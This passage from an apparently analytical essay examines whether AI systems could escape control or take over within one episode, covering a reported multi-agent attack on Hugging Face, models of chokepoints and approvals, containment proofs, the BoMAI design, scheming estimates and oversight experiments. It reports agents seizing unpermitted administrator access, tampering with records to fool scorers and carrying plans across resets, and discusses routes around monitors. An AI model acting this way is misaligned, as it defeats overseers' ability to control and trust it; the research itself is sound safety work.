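The attack is weak evidence about whether one episode is enough for an AI to escape control, because it spanned hundreds of episodes. METR found that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. In Carlsmith's terms, this was coordination between agents, or perhaps one agent spread across many runs. Nobody has shown that a single isolated run could have done the same.

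OpenAI also barely used its runtime controls before 19 July. No reviewer approved the agents' actions before they took effect, and the first alert did not lead to a stop. The attack shows how much agents can do when their developer isn't watching effectively, but not that they can defeat a developer who is. The agents were also not seeking power. When METR's investigators saw agents reason about tampering with their own records, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. An AI trying to hide from its overseers might have been much harder to detect. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are closer to a test of one episode because most of the harm came from individual long runs, but those models were not trying to escape control either.

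The attack is a real example of information outlasting a reset. An agent's messages stayed on the shared service even if its memory was reset, so another agent could continue its work. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Resetting each run separately would not have prevented this.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. METR could not determine why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because these runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer. But the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out the next day. To confine an AI to one episode, a developer would have to reset its runs and also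 prevent them from communicating with each other.

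## Does the outside world allow a decisive act in one episode?

Even if nobody stops an AI in time, physical delays could limit what it achieves in one episode. Its plan might need something that takes longer than the episode, and thinking faster does not make a chemical reaction finish sooner or a package arrive earlier.

The skeptics' argument depends on an effect that people cannot undo and that defeats later attempts at control. Severe damage would not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate arguments for the start of a harmful process, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. An AI that caused a serious accident in one episode would show only that such a process can start.

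### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, develops this view in detail. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, divides what an AI can achieve into three ingredients. Intelligence (*I*) is skill at choosing which ideas to test, given the same knowledge and computing power. Knowledge (*K*) is what the AI can look up without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Control (*C*) is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the AI's impact is

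*IKC* + *KC* + *C* = *C*(1 + *K* + *IK*).

*IKC* covers what the AI achieves by discovering something new, and *KC* covers what it achieves by following known procedures. *C* covers what access alone allows, for example when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits a powerful state.

The formula assumes that impact is proportional to control, *C*, and Luuk calls it an accounting device, not a calibrated law. If *K* is 0.5, raising *I* from 0.5 to 1 increases the impact by 14 percent, while doubling *C* doubles it. If the assumption holds, this favours runtime control, since refusing a tool call reduces *C* directly.

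One argument is that discovery requires knowledge as well as intelligence. Luuk supposes that Archimedes was about as brilliant as Einstein, but Archimedes could not have discovered relativity without algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the experiments that prompted the theory. A superintelligence would start with far more knowledge than Archimedes had. To go beyond what people already know about the physical world, however, it would need experiments, and these can be slow. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012.

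Grace (2022) makes a similar point about power in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than one person would not outdo a whole society. But she expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model, so it may be more accurate to compare AI to a large organisation than to one person.

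### What a fast catastrophe requires

Luuk lists six conditions that would together be sufficient for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks.

| Condition | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligent AI exists | Developers do not build one |
| 2. It starts with the knowledge it needs, or without it | Developers keep critical knowledge out of its training data and its reach |
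| 3. If it lacks that knowledge, it gets it quickly | Experiments are slow, or others guard the information |
| 4. It quickly turns knowledge into enough control | Critical actions need independent approval |
| 5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe | Almost nothing, since this nearly follows from how Luuk defines "enough" |
| 6. It quickly uses that ability | The AI does not want to |

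An AI could meet these conditions in three ways. Something able to cause a catastrophe might already exist behind a narrow barrier, so the AI would only have to get past it. Every decisive step might be digital, so the AI could experiment and gain control at computer speed. Or the AI might have to invent and test something physical, which Luuk expects to take months or years.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example looks like a physical invention, so Luuk's argument applies to it most directly. A skeptic could answer that existing knowledge is enough and that a superintelligence only has to put it together. Luuk replies that the outcome would then depend on the fourth condition, because the AI would still need the means to act on what it had worked out.

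### How much faster a more intelligent agent can be

Luuk models discovery as a search. At each step, an agent chooses one idea to test, and a share *r* of the available ideas would work. With probability *b*, the agent picks the best of these. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

If 10 percent of ideas would work, an agent with *b* = 0.9 succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91 percent of its tests, and an agent with *b* = 0.1 succeeds on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent. The more skilled agent is about 4.8 times as fast (0.91/0.19). This advantage approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 as the share of ideas that work falls toward zero, and it never exceeds 9, however hard the problem is.

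Authorisation delays reduce the advantage further. As an illustration that is not part of Luuk's formula, suppose that after each success, either agent must wait for an authorisation that takes as long as ten tests. The skilled agent needs an average of 1.1 tests per success and the other needs 5.3. With the delay, each success takes them as long as 11.1 and 15.3 tests, so the advantage falls to a factor of about 1.4.

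| Share of ideas that work | Tests per success (*b* = 0.1) | Tests per success (*b* = 0.9) | Advantage | Advantage with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Almost 0% | 10 | 1.1 | 9 | 1.8 |

Overseers have more reason to care about how long the AI takes than about how it compares with a weaker agent. The delay in this example makes the skilled agent about ten times slower, but if a test takes one second, the agent still succeeds every 11 seconds.

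### The simulations

Luuk tested these ideas in a simulation with 100 possible discoveries, some of which an agent can test only after making others. In five of the six scenarios, the discoveries are mixed with ideas that never work. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times at each of five skill levels. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, ten discoveries that many others depend on are chokepoints that need authorisation. Testing one of these takes 20 times as long if the test is digital and five times as long if it is physical.

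| Scenario | Average time, ordinary agent (*b* = 0.1) | Average time, superintelligent agent (*b* = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless ideas added | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
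| Physical, chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital domain, chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary agent from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, because these agents waste so little time elsewhere. This is true in relative terms, since chokepoints make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. In absolute terms, though, they delay the superintelligent agent less, by 41 units of time compared with 56 for the ordinary agent. Even with chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finishes well before an ordinary agent without them.

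Luuk also sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover. On this view, a superintelligence has a large advantage only when most ideas fail, but in the physical world such problems also involve slow tests, so a large advantage need not mean fast progress. An AI can still act quickly without a large advantage, however. In the first scenario, every agent finishes quickly because little remains to discover, so if what remained were dangerous, any agent could reach it quickly.

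Converting the units to real times shows why the domain matters so much. If a digital test takes a minute, the superintelligent agent finishes in about 10 minutes without chokepoints and 52 minutes with them. If a physical test takes a week, it needs about 10 weeks without chokepoints and 18 with them. In this model, the digital plan fits into an hour-long episode even with chokepoints, while the physical plan doesn't fit into a month even without them.

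Real chokepoints might delay a digital plan longer than the simulated ones do. In the simulation, the extra 41 units are the wait at about two chokepoints, or 20 minutes at each if a test takes a minute. If a person took a day over each approval, the same plan would take about two days.

### What the model leaves out

The speed limit depends on the skill numbers Luuk chose, and nobody has measured *b* for people or AIs. The superintelligent agent could be up to 100 times faster than an agent whose *b* is 0.009, and it was 54.5 times faster in the digital scenario without chokepoints.

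In the model, intelligence affects only which idea is tested. A real superintelligence might also design one experiment that settled many questions, or replace a slow test with a fast one. Luuk calls the fixed test time "the model's strongest structural commitment" and replies that a new method needs testing too. That is a fair point about the method's first use, but Luuk grants that later tests could then be much faster.

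The model also fixes the agent's permissions and gives it no way around a chokepoint. This omission is more serious, because skeptics expect a superintelligence to get around restrictions. A barrier that stops only less capable agents increases the advantage of more capable ones. In the earlier illustration, the skilled agent's advantage was 1.4 when both agents waited for every authorisation. If it could avoid half of the waits, its advantage would rise to 2.5. If it could avoid all of them while the other agent kept waiting, its advantage would be about 14, well above the supposed maximum of 9.

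Current AIs can change their own permissions in some systems. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face gained administrator access that nobody had given them. Luuk accepts that restricting control is "ultimately futile" if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority and a superintelligence will find it. But Luuk argues that finding a flaw would not be enough, because the AI would also need the information and access to exploit it, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all of this depends on the system.

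### The digital exception

Luuk concedes that the argument is weakest in purely digital domains, where an AI can run experiments quickly and in parallel. If the AI could also gain decisive control without leaving the digital world, the whole sequence might be fast. Luuk lists financial transfers at machine speed among the actions that could take effect before anyone responds.

Luuk's remedy is to put "physics in the loop". An action with very large consequences could require a physical key, or approval from several people through separate channels. The developer's harness can hold an action back, but owners of outside systems can add barriers that still work if the harness fails. Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken these barriers, because approvals take time and companies want their AIs to do more.

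Manipulation might defeat these barriers too. Luuk answers that persuading one person is not enough if several must approve. An AI that can fool each of three independent approvers half the time fools all three 12.5 percent of the time, while one that can fool each 95 percent of the time fools all three 86 percent of the time. Separate approvals therefore help a great deal against a moderately persuasive AI, but much less against one that almost anyone would believe.

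### Limits on prediction

An AI that could predict the world well enough might avoid slow experiments and plan around every barrier. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos prevents such prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, work well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

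Pinball is also hard to predict. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, each time the ball hits one of the machine's disks, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. At that rate, an uncertainty as small as an atom would grow to about two centimetres in 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend a prediction by only about four bounces. More intelligence doesn't help much here, because even a perfect reasoner would start with imperfect measurements.

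Heninger and Johnson suspect that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate. They leave open whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the idea to a story about a confined AI. The AI makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow. If chaos affects such chains, the AI could not have planned the outcome either.

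However, a plan does not have to rely on such predictions. Expert pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the machine by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it to them. In the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern's observation that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another points out that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. If chaos ruled out a decisive act, it might also rule out the difficult goals that people already achieve in the same unpredictable world.

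Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working. If the AI can't retry failed steps, the plan succeeds 33 percent of the time. If it can detect a failed step and retry it once, the plan succeeds 82 percent of the time. Chaos is therefore a weak objection to a plan that the AI can keep correcting, though it is a strong objection to one that depends on a single remark.

To make corrections, the AI must stay in contact with what it is trying to control. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* says that a chaotic system stops doing what someone wanted once they lose their connection to it. Ending an episode breaks that connection, unless the AI has left behind something that can make corrections, such as another running agent. Retries also take time and can leave visible failures, so a plan that tolerates errors may be easier for overseers to notice.

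### How much fits into one episode

METR, which investigated the July attack, measures the difficulty of tasks that AIs can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50 percent success. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person could do ten hours of human work within a one-hour limit.

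In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) of METR gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

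The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who were timed on the tasks were unusually fast or slow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

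A long time horizon is only weak evidence that an AI could carry out a takeover of similar length. If a plan required five tasks, each at the limit of a model's 50 percent horizon, it would work about 3 percent of the time. Models also do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. An AI trying to take power would often have to use judgement on tasks like these.

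Where a computer can check the work, AIs can achieve far more in a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of the company's agents found the solution in 88 hours, with a combined running time of up to about 100 years. Because a group of agents did the work, the result doesn't show what a single episode could achieve, but it does show how much a developer can allow to happen in less than four days.

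Mathematics is also the clearest case of Luuk's digital exception, because an agent can test an idea without waiting for the physical world. An 88-hour run has time for 5,280 one-minute tests in sequence, but only three day-long tests and no week-long ones. Extra agents could run more tests in parallel, but they could not shorten a chain in which each test depends on the previous result. Luuk adds that a theorem gives an AI no control over the physical world until someone builds something with it.

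A longer run gives the AI time for plans that would not fit into a shorter run, but it also gives overseers more chances to notice them. The table shows how often plans of different lengths would succeed if overseers had a fixed, independent chance of catching a plan in each hour that the AI works on it.

| Time the plan needs | 8-hour limit, 5% chance of catching it per hour | 88-hour limit, 5% per hour | 88-hour limit, 1% per hour |
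|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 29% | 79% |
| 88 hours | 0% | 1% | 41% |

The eight-hour limit rules out the longer plans but not the two-hour plan. With a longer limit, catching a plan depends on how well the overseers notice preparations. If they have a 5 percent chance of noticing each hour, they catch almost every 88-hour plan, but at 1 percent they miss two in five.

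The extra hours help overseers only if the AI does something suspicious during them. An AI with a two-hour plan could work normally for 86 hours and act at whatever moment looked best. A longer run would then give it more moments to choose from without exposing more of the plan. Limits on running time also work only if the AI cannot continue the plan in its next episode, for example by reading notes it left in a file.

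An AI could also start a slow process that continues without it after the episode ends, such as by placing an order or persuading someone to begin a project that takes weeks. Stopping the run would no longer prevent the first step, but people would have those weeks to notice the project and cancel it. The AI could not respond to their interference because its context would have been wiped.

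## What proofs and measurements say about overseeing a more capable system

Overseers' ability to stop an AI within one episode depends heavily on whether they can recognise a harmful plan. Some researchers have tried to prove that nobody could reliably recognise a superintelligence's harmful plans. Others have designed an agent that would have no reason to make such plans, or measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones.

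### Why no program can detect every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021; preprint 2016) that the limits of computation rule out total containment of a superintelligence. Their argument relies on the halting problem, the task of determining from a program and its input whether the program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

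To see why, suppose a checking program were always right. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which would make the checker wrong. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that predicts whether each author will write a sequel. The catalogue is wrong as soon as one author reads the prediction and defies it.

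Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program that does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world.
2. If *T* stops, it does something that harms people.

The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

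Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a superintelligence when it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. They assume that it could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Perfect containment would then require a procedure, which they call Harm, that decides whether running any given program on any given input would harm people.

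The proof rules out only a program that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one, and a developer can settle for much less. A rule that blocks every action is trivial to program and never lets a harmful one through, but it makes the AI useless. A developer can instead block whatever looks doubtful and accept some false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate method could have an arbitrarily small error rate. If errors were random and affected one episode in a million, any single episode would be very safe, though a million episodes would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one error. A scheming AI might cause errors more often than that by looking for cases the method gets wrong.

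The proof also concerns arbitrary programs, but a developer needs to understand only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Anyone who reads the program can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That would be a real restriction on today's agents, which often write and run code.

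Particular programs can still be very hard to predict. The 2016 preprint discusses busy beavers, the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping among all machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify them. At the time, people believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but had not proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people could answer the question for these machines despite the general result, but it took decades, and a language model is vastly more complicated.

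### What a time limit changes

The halting argument does not apply to a run with a fixed step limit. If a developer cuts off every program after a million steps, someone can simulate a program for that many steps and check whether it reaches a harmful one.

Melo and colleagues base a proposal on this. A neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and developers already cap the number of tokens in an output. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Melo and colleagues warn that an agent loop might still continue forever, even if each call to the model ends. Limiting the total number of steps in the run ensures that the episode ends, so a computer could in principle determine whether it would produce a forbidden output.

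The computation might be too large to carry out in practice, because covering every input of *L* bits takes 2ᴸ checks. For 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ checks, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking only the outputs the model produces and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless substitute, which is much like holding an action for review. This requires a function that determines whether an output is acceptable, and they say defining it would be the main difficulty.

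A time limit does not help solve that problem. In the proof, harm is a labelled step in a program, whereas the harm from a real output depends on the outside world. A developer who holds outputs for review already has every word that a perfect simulation of the model would show, but may be unable to foresee the effects, as Yudkowsky argued.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a finite limit doesn't provide a general guarantee. No algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems, and none can always determine whether a safe system will remain safe after it modifies itself. A computer can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, though the computation may be impractical. These results matter most for an AI that keeps rewriting itself, and less for an episode in which the developer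 fixes the model's weights, memory and running time, unless the AI uses the episode to build a successor.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not provide the missing guarantee, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own auditor. This argument doesn't rule out a fallible monitor. The paper also proves that every limited checking scheme that accepts correct evidence will miss some possible sequence of harmful changes. But the proof doesn't show how easily an AI could find such a sequence, and a monitor that caught 99 percent of real attempts would still be very useful.

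### An agent with nothing to gain outside the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent that would have no reason to seek power over the outside world, rather than a way to detect harmful plans. The agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps.

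BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for that episode are final, so outside power is useless to it. Suppose one answer would earn a reward of 0.9, and another would earn 0.8 but lead the operator to do something that later gave the agent power worth 1,000. BoMAI compares only 0.9 with 0.8, so it gives the first answer. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would choose the same way even if it were omniscient and saw exactly how to take over.

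The formal proof is more complicated, because the agent has to learn how the world works and might learn something false. For example, it might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored in memory, even if that number changes later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the truth. Cohen and colleagues try to rule it out by making the agent favour explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They expect an explanation to need less memory if it leaves out what happens in the outside world during the episode.

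The argument depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nothing the agent does can affect the outside world before its rewards are final | Outside power could help it get more reward in the current episode |
| The agent's possible explanations include the true one | It might never learn that outside power is useless |
| Accurate explanations that give the agent a reason to influence the outside world need more memory than the true one | The preference for low memory use might not rule them out |
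| Nobody has tampered with the computer | The agent might not follow the algorithm |
| The agent values only its reward in the current episode | It might give up reward now to gain power later |

Cohen and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, a strong enough preference for low memory use makes the probability that their agent, BoMAI, eventually becomes and stays unambitious as close to 1 as desired. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular episode is safe, least of all the first. They give only an informal reason to expect early episodes to be safe, which is that well before the agent knows enough to make elaborate plans, it should learn that opening the door ends its rewards. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

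BoMAI's design removes a motive for taking power, but not the ability. The operator reads the agent's text and later leaves the room, so an agent that cared about the outside world could try to influence it through the operator, like the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment. BoMAI's indifference to the outside world also gives it no reason to avoid causing harm there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would try to give convincing answers, which would be correct only to the extent that the operator could tell the difference. A convincing but faulty drug design could hurt people even if the agent wanted nothing outside the room.

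A more serious concern, in their view, is that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent could act only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside. This seems right if the operator does nothing, but then the episode also produces nothing useful.

Today's agents, unlike BoMAI, can act on the outside world during an episode, and sometimes they can reach the systems that score them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about their scoring during their runs. BoMAI's sealed room is meant to remove the incentive for this kind of behavior. Carlsmith points out that an AI that wants only reward in the current episode might still try to escape or take over to get it, especially if the episode is long. Short-term goals are therefore much less reassuring without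 something like the room.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Even a perfect room would not be enough to constrain an agent that cared about what happened after the door opened. In the example with the two answers, suppose the agent gave later power a weight of *w* relative to reward now. It would choose the manipulative answer if 0.8 + 1,000*w* > 0.9, that is, if *w* were above 0.0001. An agent that expected to gain a lot later could therefore choose manipulation even if it cared very little about the future.

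Cohen and colleagues avoid this by writing BoMAI's objective directly into the algorithm that chooses its actions. Developers of language models cannot do that. They train a model to behave in ways that earn reward, and the model may learn a goal that extends beyond the period the reward covers, as in Carlsmith's gold-coin example.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why training might produce goals that extend beyond the episode. Goals don't have time limits by default, so a model given five minutes for each maths problem might learn the goal of solving the problem, however long it takes. A model might also learn a time limit in tokens or steps instead of minutes, which need not match the length of the episode. Some developers may want an AI to have long-term goals, such as increasing a company's profits over many years.

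Training also pushes against such goals when they reduce the model's reward. The maths model will get a low score if it spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can also test for this tendency deliberately by offering a model fewer gold coins now in exchange for more in a later episode, and train it not to accept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method if developers use it before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants as many coins as possible over all time might refuse the offer so that developers don't change its goal.

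In 2023, Carlsmith estimated that if standard training methods produced a goal-directed model that understood its situation and was somewhat better than people, there was a 25 percent chance it would be a schemer. A schemer's goals extend beyond the episode by definition, so his estimate implies at least a 25 percent chance of such goals. The estimate is one person's judgement, but if it is right, it would be a mistake to rely on a trained model being as short-sighted as BoMAI.

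### Measuring oversight with Elo scores

Neither proof provides a success rate for overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated success rates from games between language models. In each game, one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. The researchers rated both sides with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If the Houdini's score is *D* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

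1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when the scores are equal, 24 percent when it trails by 200 points, 9 percent when it trails by 400 and 1 percent when it trails by 800.

These scores measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with a separate Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Skill at a game doesn't have to rise one point for each point of general ability. A model might be too weak to play at all, or so strong that it can't improve further. For example, two superintelligences playing tic-tac-toe would always draw. Between those extremes, extra general ability improves skill much more in some games than in others, and the improvement can differ between the two sides of the same game.

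Suppose a Guard and a Houdini have the same general ability, and the rules favour the Guard by 300 points. The developer then replaces the Houdini with a model that has 400 more points of general ability.

| Houdini's gain in skill per point of general ability | Houdini's position in the game | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 points behind | 85% |
| 0.5 | 100 points behind | 64% |
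| 1 | 100 points ahead | 36% |
| 2 | 500 points ahead | 5% |

The gap in general ability is the same in every row, but the Guard's chance ranges from 5 to 85 percent. A developer could use runtime control to give the Guard a larger head start, for example by holding every action until the Guard has studied it. But such measures would have to add about 910 points to raise the Guard's chance from 9 to 95 percent, and nobody has measured how many they add.

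Engels and colleagues tested four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard does | How skill changed with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, but debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps a group find its one hidden opponent | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
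| Backdoor Code | Decides whether a program has a hidden flaw | Houdinis improved much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improved, but Houdinis barely did | 9.4% |

These percentages are estimates for a 400-point gap, but the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from a small Llama model to a version of GPT-4o, so the estimates extend the fitted trends beyond the data. They also describe *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance, and a single step was one of the options, so in their model direct oversight of the strongest AI would do no better than these figures.

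Intermediate steps help only if the game favours the overseer enough. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, and skill rises one for one with ability, direct oversight across a 400-point gap works 9 percent of the time. With four 100-point steps, each step works 36 percent of the time, so the whole chain works less than 2 percent of the time. If Guards instead have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight across the same gap works 50 percent of the time, and a chain of two 200-point steps works 58 percent of the time.

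The 51.7 percent result for Debate is barely better than chance, though much higher than the others, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The low figure for Wargames seems to reflect how hard the game is for a weak Guard. Clever Houdinis probably aren't the main cause, because stronger models were hardly better at that role than weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to produce a program with a working flaw, but the working flaws were no harder to detect. The Houdinis' rising scores therefore did not come from better concealment, which is mildly encouraging.

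### From small models to superintelligence

The games are useful evidence that the success of oversight depends on the task as well as the gap in ability. A developer could use similar tests to find tasks on which reviewers do well, and give a powerful AI only those. But the games are weak evidence about how often people could control a superintelligence, because the models were following instructions to deceive, and Engels and colleagues note that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. The hidden flaws were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

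More fundamentally, extrapolating a trend from models that people can understand cannot show at what point an AI would start to devise plans that people cannot recognise. The estimates might therefore be far too high for superintelligence. They might also be too low for a developer with good runtime controls, since the Guards in most of the games could only discuss what they saw and give a verdict, and could not ask for another output or cut off the Houdini's access to its tools.

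Control that succeeds in one episode would also have to succeed in later ones. Engels and colleagues propose measuring a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50 percent. If each episode had an independent 1 percent chance of a permanent loss of control, the half-life would be 69 episodes, and at 0.1 percent it would be 693. A developer running thousands of episodes a day would need a far lower failure rate.

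*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, another run of the same model criticised it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer to the judge without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In one of those three, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, which could solve about twice as many of the puzzles.

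Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A developer could therefore get a single critique before an action takes effect without slowing the agent much. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it made no difference. Judges in those pairings also checked the work themselves much less often once they had a critic's opinion.

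These results show that a weaker judge can benefit from a stronger model's help, at least when the answers are checkable, but they don't overturn the general pattern. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) still summarises earlier research as showing that oversight becomes less successful as the capability gap grows. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law, and that critics might not help on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. The critics in their tests had no reason to mislead the judge, whereas a second run of a scheming model might have one.
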